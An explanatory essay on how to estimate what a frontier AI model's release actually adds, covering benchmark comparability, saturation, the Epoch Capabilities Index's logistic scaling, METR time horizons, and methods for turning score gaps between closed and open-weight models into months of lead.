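# The counterfactual impact of releasing a frontier AI model

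## What it means for a release to make a difference

The counterfactual impact of releasing an AI model is the difference between what happens with the release and what would have happened without it. Economists and physicians use the same comparison to judge job-training schemes and drugs. Some trainees would have found work anyway and some patients would have recovered anyway, so counting every success overstates the effect of the scheme or drug. For an AI model, what would have happened without the release depends mostly on other companies. Several of them sell models of similar strength, and much of what a new model can do may already be available elsewhere.

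A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, read charts, work on physics problems and draft contracts. Companies apply the word "frontier" freely to their own products. OpenAI used the phrase "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Google used "our next frontier model" in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it, whether in an app, through a paid interface on which other firms build software, or by publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release).

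As of December 2026, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) have the strongest public models. Meta, SpaceX and Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi are some way behind, but in October Meta, Xiaomi and SpaceX were in the top six of Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, an independent ranking. A rival is any other developer whose models could supply the same capability. A model's predecessor is the same developer's earlier flagship, usually about twelve months older.

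Evaluators compare models using benchmarks, standardised tests that they can give to many models and repeat over time. Terminal-Bench-Science, for instance, consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out on a computer's command line. The model passes a task only if its work passes every check. Since one test covers little, evaluators also average several. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine in version 5 of its Intelligence Index. When the firm introduced that version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50.

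### Three questions that look like one

Suppose a town's only pharmacy stocks 880 medicines, and a chain opens a second one across the street that stocks 900, including all of the same 880. The residents gain access to 20 more medicines. The chain can accurately advertise three times the range of its last new shop, which stocked 300 medicines in another county, but that comparison doesn't measure what the residents gained. If the first pharmacy had already ordered the other 20 medicines for delivery in March, the residents gain only the use of them between now and March.

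The same three quantities exist for an AI model, and people often confuse them. The developer's own gain is how much better the model is than its predecessor (300 medicines to 900). The model's lead is how much better it is than rivals' models today, and this may be negative. The time gained is how much sooner the world gets a capability because of the release. Only the time gained is counterfactual, since it depends on what rivals would have done and when.

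OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 shows the difference between a model's gain over its predecessor and its lead over the best model already available. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the model a score of 62, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. But that was 3 points behind Anthropic's model, which had come out eight days earlier and scores 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's release therefore did not give the world a higher overall score any sooner. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, also noted on launch day that the model was not scoring quite as high as Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

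But an overall score can hide real additions. On the same day, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science and on its tests of robotics and of building interactive 3D scenes. It also found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. For most users, a capability that few can afford is different from the same capability at a seventh of the price, so a release may matter more for its price than for any new capability.

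A positive lead may not mean much time gained either. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, and Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it first with 59 points, one ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Google at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. When general release followed on 10 November, Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, described its benchmark results as "then-industry leading", because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the day before. Carbon brought that level of overall score forward by at most twelve days for the defenders, assuming Anthropic would have kept to its date regardless, and not at all for the general public. A staged release has a different counterfactual impact on each group that gets access.

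That assumption about Anthropic's date is the weak point in this and every such estimate, because a release can change what rivals do. A new model may lead them to hurry, cut prices or copy a safety practice, just as a second pharmacy may lead the first to open on Sundays. Benchmark scores don't measure these effects. In a forum discussion, *was releasing claude 3 net negative*, contributors argued about one of Anthropic's earlier models largely on these grounds. One of them held that Anthropic's place near the frontier had let it set trends that other companies followed, and that more resources went to safety as a result.

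### What a launch announcement covers

Launch announcements normally show how much a new model improves on the developer's own earlier ones, and little else. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the world's most intelligent, but its before-and-after figures for computer use were against its own GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a desktop computer, up from 65.7%, and took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it exceeded all of the company's prior releases. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic measured speed and clarity against its own earlier Fable and Mythos models. Developers have legitimate reasons to make these comparisons, since they can test their own older models at will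 and their existing customers want to know whether to switch.

Some launches compare the new model with its rivals. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table with columns for OpenAI's and Google's models, and a few rows show that a model's gain over its predecessor is only loosely connected to its lead over rivals.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
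| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 72.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 68.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 29.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Online search (WANDR) | 68.7% | 82.1% | none listed |

Anthropic gained almost 29 points on chart reading, but nearly all of that was catching up to GPT-6 Astra, which anyone could already use and which scored 71.0%. On business workflows, Anthropic gained 20 points, but its new model was still behind Gemini 4 Carbon. In robotics, by contrast, it gained 37 points, and the one listed rival had already matched only about two of them.

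Even so, a table like this only partly shows how a model compares with its rivals. Anthropic chose which models to list, and it left out Gemini 4 Argon, which had led Artificial Analysis' own version of the business-workflow test two weeks earlier. Anthropic also ran the robotics test itself. Three rows of the full table contain no rival's score, and in one of the cybersecurity rows each company's result comes from a different set of tasks, so those results cannot be compared. The improvement also looks smaller when measured from Anthropic's other recent model, Opus 5.5, which had already reached 64.4% on chart reading and 39.4% on robotics.

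Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2, at a twentieth of Fable's cost. (Fable's score excludes nine tasks on which a weaker fallback model was used instead.) If both figures are right, GPT-6 Astra was already slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on that test, so all of OpenAI's gain went beyond what Anthropic had. But a launch announcement can't show how much sooner the release made this level of performance available, because that depends on when a rival will reach the same level, which nobody outside the rival company knows on launch day.

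### Novel, impressive, dangerous

A capability is novel if no rival's model has it. A model is impressive if it does hard things well, even if rivals' models do too. It is dangerous if people could do serious harm with it, or if it could do harm itself. News coverage tends to conflate the three, but in practice they don't always occur together.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was impressive but added little. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to two Chinese models, concluded that Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level capability but offered no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models after accounting for its speed and the amount of text it generates. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis made a similar distinction in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, calling Gemini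 4 Neon "an impressive improvement from Google but still overrated". The model could be much better than Google's earlier ones and still be ranked higher than it deserves.

A model can also trail overall but lead on a particular test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' October index, but had the highest score of any model measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests. No model led all nine tests, and six models led at least one. Coming first on a test is weaker than having an ability that no other model has, and a narrow lead may be noise. But an analyst who looked only at the top of the overall ranking would have missed Kimi's result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a model with a qualitatively new ability, such as one that could help with biological laboratory work, may need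 thorough safety assessment even if it scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

The danger of a release is another separate matter, because it depends on safeguards and on who has access as well as on capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and equally capable, but their releases carry quite different risks. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that pass many questions about biology and computer security to weaker models, and offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.

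A capability does not have to be new to be dangerous. Many developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as giving a person with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. Whether a model crosses such a threshold depends on what it can do, even if other models have already crossed it. Some theoretical work also supports looking at differences between actors. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study a developer that either gives its newest model to everyone at once or gives it first to those who defend computer systems, which leaves attackers one generation behind. In that game, welfare depended on the gap in capability between defenders and attackers, and hardly on the level that both shared. The inputs are estimates of what five real models can do, so the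 result illustrates a mechanism but does not measure it. Still, it gives a reason why a very strong model that both sides already have in some form may change less than a middling one that only one side has.

### Who needs the answer, and over what interval

Forecasters need to know how much difference each release makes to judge whether AI progress has sped up. If five developers each gain ten points on their predecessors in the same year, and all end at about the same level, the frontier has moved by about ten points. Someone who adds up the gains in the five launch announcements will get fifty.

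The question matters to developers deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how some companies' safety policies now let them weigh a model's risk against what competitors have already released and, in some conditions, relax their own precautions. How well such a policy works depends on how accurately the company estimates what competitors' models can do.

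When a government restricts one AI supplier, the effect also depends on what other suppliers offer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* mentions Western debates over restricting Chinese models, and an American bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, that would bar federal agencies from acquiring AI from foreign adversaries, with some exceptions. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a commentary written after the release of Kimi K3, raises the question of how laboratories and the state should act if they expect a capability to be public in two months. In that case, a rule that delays one company by two months may provide only two months to prepare. That could be well worth having, but legislators ought to know that this may be all the rule achieves.

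All of these people have to choose an interval, and launch announcements are a poor guide to it. Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, which was about ten weeks old, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). A rival may not have released a new model in those ten weeks, so a lead may reflect only the order in which companies published. Twelve months gives every company time to release one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that tracks share prices around launches, lists 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek between 2024 and early 2026. That is roughly one a month, so a year includes about a dozen, most of them from competitors of the company whose model is being assessed.

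The interval could be nine months or fifteen instead of a year, as long as the whole field has advanced in that time. Comparing the new model with the developer's year-old predecessor then overstates what the release added, because rivals made most of the same progress. An estimate of the release's effect has to subtract that shared progress.

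## Putting rival models on one scale

To subtract the progress that rivals share, an analyst needs comparable scores for every company's models, but published benchmark scores are seldom comparable. Developers choose which tests to report, and two companies may run the same test differently. One may let its model search the web or run code, or give it several attempts at each question and count the best. Scores can also differ with the reasoning effort setting, which most current models have and which controls how much text the model works through before it answers.

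These settings can matter as much as the choice of model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected published scores for 34 models, including GPT-5.4 at two levels of effort. Going from the standard level to a very high one raised GPT-5.4's score on a science test by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict. Readers can correct for such differences only if someone reports them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

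A model's score also depends on how evaluators handle questions that its safeguards flag. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, explains that the interface most evaluators used returned a refusal to these questions. An evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and count its answer. Artificial Analysis used the older model's answers on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Customers received the combination of the two models, so an estimate of what the public gained should include those answers, while an estimate of what Anthropic can build should leave them out.

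### When a test runs out of room

Identical settings don't help if the test is too easy. A benchmark is saturated when strong models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The maximum is often below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys or leave out information that the model needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews benchmarks for such faults. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had graded one new benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

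Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them faulty, so that no model can score above 95% except by luck. Model A scores 93%, missing 20 of the 950 sound questions, and model B scores 95%, missing none. Model B may be only slightly better than A, or it may be able to solve problems far harder than any on the test, but its score would be the same either way. A much stronger successor to B, released next year, would also score 95%.

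Saturation therefore biases an estimate of what a release added, usually towards zero, because the new model and its rivals all score close to the same ceiling. In Amin's data, the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but their scores were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Someone who looked only at the coding test would have called the five models equal.

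### One curve for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way round both missing scores and saturated tests. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, borrowed the idea from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, then gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

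expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises above that level, the expected score climbs steeply at first, then more slowly as it nears 100%. The slope sets how quickly the score climbs. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of roughly equal difficulty produce a steep curve, which makes the test very sensitive to differences between models near that level and nearly useless elsewhere. Questions of widely varying difficulty produce a shallower curve, which covers a wider range of models but separates any two of them less sharply.

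Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its current index compares two tests that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale, but different slopes. When a model improves from 140 to 150 on that scale, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on the shallower test, WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper one, ARC-AGI. One developer could therefore announce a gain of 20 points and another a gain of 47 for the same improvement.

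The curve also shows how large a capability gain saturation can hide. If the curve for the earlier test with the 95% ceiling levels off at 95% instead of 100%, a rise from 93% to 94.5%, which is 15 more correct answers out of 1,000, takes as much additional capability as a rise from 31.5% to 63.5%.

To see how overlapping tests tie a scale together, consider three models and two tests, with some scores missing.

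| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | not taken |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | not taken | 73% |

Assume for now that both slopes are 1. The scale has no natural zero, so set test 1's difficulty to 0. Rearranging the formula shows that a model's capability minus a test's difficulty equals the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). Model X scored 50% on test 1, which gives a difference of 0, so its capability is 0. Model Y's 88% on test 1 gives a difference of 2, so its capability is 2. Y scored 27% on test 2, which gives a difference of −1, so that test's difficulty is 3. Model Z's 73% on test 2 gives a difference of 1, so its capability is 4. This places Z four units above X, even though they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 98% on test 1 and X about 5% on test 2.

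But this result depends on a single model, Y, and on the assumed slope. If test 2's slope were 0.5, its difficulty would be 4 and model Z's capability would be 6, and all four scores would fit just as well. X's score on test 2 would show which slope is right, since 5% would imply a slope of 1 and 12% would imply 0.5. A comparison between two rivals who report few tests in common can be this fragile, even if the result is a precise number.

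Ho and colleagues had far more overlap. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together, rather than step by step, until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. To fix the scale, they gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They didn't use release dates or the computing power behind each model, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise over time.

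The best available model's score rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. The ten strongest models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. Ho and colleagues concluded from this that the leading laboratories were well within a year of one another, and more likely a few months apart.

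A common scale measures a developer's improvement over an earlier model of its own and its lead over rivals in the same units. GPT-5 was 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, but only 0.14 above xAI's Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier.

The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest tests, which have little data behind them. Few models do well on these tests, so most scores are on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the tests' difficulty as a result. This makes a new release harder to judge, because older tests that every rival has mastered can't show whether it is ahead.

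### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the method into a regularly updated ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the same curve, rescaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score means nothing on its own, but ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

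Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index when it came out in November, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined it in the top two. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high rank on the index shows how a model compares with others on benchmarks, but reveals little about how close it is to replacing an employee.

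Scores on the index can also change after they are published. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October Fable 5.1 was at 166, and by 11 November Astra was at 169. Epoch fits all the models together, so each batch of new results can shift every score a little. In November it also changed its statistical method, which moved the stronger models' scores by about one point on average. Both scores in a comparison have to come from the same edition of the index, because an analyst who subtracts a rival's old score from a new model's current one could find a lead of two or three points that doesn't exist.

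The published ranges alone are not enough to judge how much confidence a lead deserves. In Epoch AI's figures for models from the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 with an interval from 153.1 to 164.1. Each interval covers more than ten points, about nine months of progress at the recent pace, and the two mostly overlap. The order may still be more reliable than the overlap suggests, because if Epoch has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark, the error shifts the scores of all the models that took it in the same direction and may barely change the gap between two of them.

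The new Bayesian method deals with this directly. It produces thousands of plausible versions of the whole table, each with its own capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and an analyst can count how many of them show one model as more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues calculate this way that GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The second figure matters for estimating what Astra's release added, because it leaves a 28% chance that a rival's model was more capable.

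Some errors in the index don't cancel out when models are compared. Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index overstates what those rivals can do, and the gap in scores understates what a closed model's release added. Epoch also takes some scores from developers' own reports, which may be selective. It reduces this problem by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which also include unflattering results.

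### Changing tests and human hours

Artificial Analysis avoids most of the problems caused by differing settings because it runs the same tests on every model in its Intelligence Index. The index is therefore a good guide to how models compare on a given day. But a combined index saturates when its component tests do, so the firm replaces tests from time to time. The index had ten tests in June and nine later in the summer, when *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 63 with the same effort setting.

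Larger revisions make scores from different dates impossible to compare. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 65 on the version then in use, at a setting just below its maximum effort. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5. The equal scores obscure an improvement. Fable 5.1 can have scored no more than 58 on version 5, because that was the leading model's score when the version appeared in October. The firm has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Anyone who uses the Intelligence Index to measure a gain over a year-old predecessor needs the old model's score on the new version.

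The evaluation group METR measures capability in human working time, a unit that needs no anchor. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time people take. A two-hour horizon is easier to picture than a score of 150 on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, but it covers a narrower range of work.

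The two kinds of measure agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and a year's progress on their scale, 0.55 units, corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long. The measures agree less well on when progress accelerated and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, while METR's horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

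METR's measure now has a saturation problem too. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had gone from a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested. To extend the scale, an evaluator has to pay experts for days of work on each task and find tasks that are both long and easy to mark. Most long projects are hard to mark because somebody has to judge the quality of the result. Once a model does a task better than the people who were timed on it, the hours they took no longer provide an upper reference point for its ability.

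### One scale or several

All these indices represent a model's ability with a single number. There is decent evidence that this is reasonable, because a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at the others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.)

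But there can be large exceptions. Suppose a rival's model scores 80% on coding and 60% on interpreting images, and a new release scores 60% on coding and 80% on interpreting images. Both average 70%, so the overall index shows no lead. Yet the release gives people who work with images a model that scores 20 points higher on that work than the rival's.

Amin's study measured how common such exceptions are for coding and science. Across 34 models that ten laboratories released between June 2024 and March 2026, the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores was 0.72, so about half of the variation in one score goes with variation in the other. A model's coding score alone predicts its science score to within about 16 points either way, which is wider than most gaps between rivals.

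The exceptions also follow a pattern by company. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points higher in science than their coding scores would predict, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. A Google model would therefore typically score about 12 points higher in science than an Anthropic model with the same coding score. The direction agrees with Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which covers more tests. It finds the software advantage across most generations of Claude, and that the gap in maths may be narrowing.

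Parts of Amin's analysis are less secure. Most of the scores come from the developers themselves, and the figures for each laboratory rest on a handful of models. Amin also describes Anthropic as swinging towards coding with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recovering with Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 came out twelve days before Sonnet 4.6, according to Epoch's data. The difference between them looks more like an effect of model size than a change over time.

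A correlation of 0.72 between coding and science performance, measured across nearly two years of models, doesn't guarantee an equally high correlation among models released in the same month. Newer models tend to be better at both, which by itself raises the correlation. A new model competes with others released around the same time, and these can easily differ more in their particular strengths than in overall ability.

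Novelty therefore has to be checked in each domain as well as overall. Epoch publishes versions of its index for separate fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate the models' capabilities using only that field's tests. A model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well on maths tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

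A model's overall score can be a poor guide to how far its release advanced the frontier in a particular field. In the scores that Lee reported, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall. Its 170 in maths was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, so anyone who wanted a model for programming could already get a better one from Anthropic. The release therefore moved the frontier in maths but not in software engineering, although the overall lead would suggest a small advance in every field.

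The separate indices are less precise than the general one. Epoch computes an index from as few as two benchmarks, so a single odd result can move it a long way, and an analyst who checks ten fields is likely to find a lead in one of them by chance. The indices are useful for comparing rivals at one date. But Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether the frontier has moved faster in maths than in software over the past year. To measure that, an analyst needs individual tests that both the old and the new models took and that neither has saturated.

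A general index can also leave out a field. Epoch's contains almost no tests of computer security, so the group calculates a separate cyber index from 34 additional benchmarks.

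## Turning a score gap into months of lead

A gap in points is hard to act on. Suppose a hospital's security staff use the best closed model to find faults in its software, and want to fix them before criminals can download an equally good model. They need to know how many weeks they have, which they can't work out from an eight-point gap alone. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

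Months also suit the counterfactual question because its answer is an amount of time gained. But analysts convert points into months in at least three ways, which can give very different results for the same two models.

### Three measures of a lead

The leader is the company with the higher score, and the follower is the other company. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current score. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes this lag as D − T for an open-weight model, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high.

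The forward-looking lag is the time from the release of the leader's current best-scoring model until the follower reaches that model's score.

The lead over trend leaves the follower out. It is how many months earlier the leader's model appeared than past progress would have predicted for its score:

lead over trend in months = 12 × (model's score − trend's score on the release date) / (points gained per year)

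In an invented case, scores have risen by 12 points a year, and Company A releases a model scoring 160 on 1 January 2026.

| Best score on | 1 Oct 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 152 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Company B | 148 | 152 | 156 | 160 |
| Past trend | 149 | 152 | 155 | 157 |

On 1 January company B has 152 points, which A reached on 1 October, so the backward-looking lag is three months. B reaches 160 on 1 June, so the forward-looking lag is five months. A's model is 8 points above the trend, and 8 points at 12 a year is a lead over trend of eight months. (B happens to be exactly on the trend in January. If it were not, dividing A's lead over B by the yearly rate would give yet another number.)

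The answers differ because A covered those 8 points in three months, B needed five, and progress at the trend rate would have taken eight. The forward-looking lag of five months measures what A's release added, provided B would have kept the same schedule without it. But nobody could have calculated that lag in January, and of the two measures available then, A's own pace gave a figure two months too short and the trend gave one three months too long.

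Real figures show the same discrepancy. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one between January and late May 2026, with a backward-looking lag of four months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Some of the difference comes from how Epoch treats ties. It recalculates the index many times from resampled data, and counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch requires the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. The 5% rule favours followers, especially when scores are noisy, because more pairs of models then count as level.

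Estimates of the lead over trend also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of trend in computer security, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

### Open-weight models on 3 December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to calculate backward-looking lags for the two leading open-weight models, one Chinese and one American. Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models on the index with a score of 368.

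| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag when weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 days to 93 although its score stayed the same. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December, another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, so anyone who relied on open weights was using capabilities that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo's weights had been out for only two days, so its two figures are almost the same.

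A follower's lag grows by a day each day and drops when the follower releases a better model, so it is lowest on launch day. Raschka lists several launch-day lags, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. If a follower released a model every four months, and each was two months behind at launch, its lag would grow from two months to six before each new release and average four. Epoch's four-month figure is an average over every day of the period, so it is a better guide to the typical lag than a list of launch-day figures.

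The backward-looking lag also doesn't reflect the leader's latest progress. Fable 5.2 came out five days after Kimi's weights and raised the record to 31 points above Kimi's score, but Kimi's lag grew that day by the usual one day. In June, yaroslavvb noted the same limitation for another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

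Dividing Kimi's 31-point gap by the recent rate of progress takes Fable 5.2's jump into account. Closed models went from at least 323 points on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, to 368 on 9 November. They gained at most 45 points in 153 days, so gaining 31 points at that rate would take at least 105 days. This estimate is rough because it uses only five months of progress, but it is somewhat longer than 93 days. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which none of the calculations include.

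### Leads that have not ended

On 3 December, 24 days after the release of Fable 5.2, no open-weight model had reached 368. Fable 5.2's forward-looking lag was therefore more than 24 days. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, meaning that they know when the interval began and that it has lasted at least this long, but not when it will end. The same thing happens when a medical trial finishes with some patients still alive.

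The uncertainty disappears once the follower catches up. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months were R1's backward-looking lag on its launch day and also o1-preview's forward-looking lag, which nobody could have known in September. On any one date, the two lags differ because the backward-looking lag is based on the follower's score and the forward-looking lag on the leader's.

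Averaging only the leads that have ended underestimates the length of a typical lead, because short leads are more likely to have ended by the time anyone calculates the average.

| Released | Age at the review | Rival catches up after | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 months | 4 months | ended at 4 months |
| April | 9 months | 14 months | still open |
| July | 6 months | 4 months | ended at 4 months |
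| October | 3 months | 10 months | still open |

The two completed leads average four months, but all four leads will average eight once the other two end. Including the open leads at their present ages raises the average only to five. A better method, standard in medicine, is to take the leads followed for at least four months and calculate the share that ended by then. Two of these three leads did, so an estimated third of leads last longer than four months. The true share is half, but using only the completed leads would give an estimate of zero.

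This bias can matter in published work. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. It averaged only over scores that both open and closed models had reached, so it left out the leads that closed models still held. The average gap in score, which Epoch could measure on any date, was 7 points, or six months of progress even at 14 points a year. The lenient rule on ties explains part of the difference, but leaving out unfinished leads also lowers the estimate.

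Ihle avoids the bias by using the backward-looking lag and dating each gap to the day an open-weight model closed it. This makes today's figure comparable with earlier ones, because none of them depends on future releases. However, if leads are now getting longer, this method will show it only after followers have caught up.

### A forecast that came due

An analyst who needs the forward-looking lag before it is known may try to estimate it by extending a trend. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written by a founder of the AI company Doubleword and dated 22 June 2026, did this for open-weight models. It plotted their backward-looking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line of best fit reached zero on 3 December 2026.

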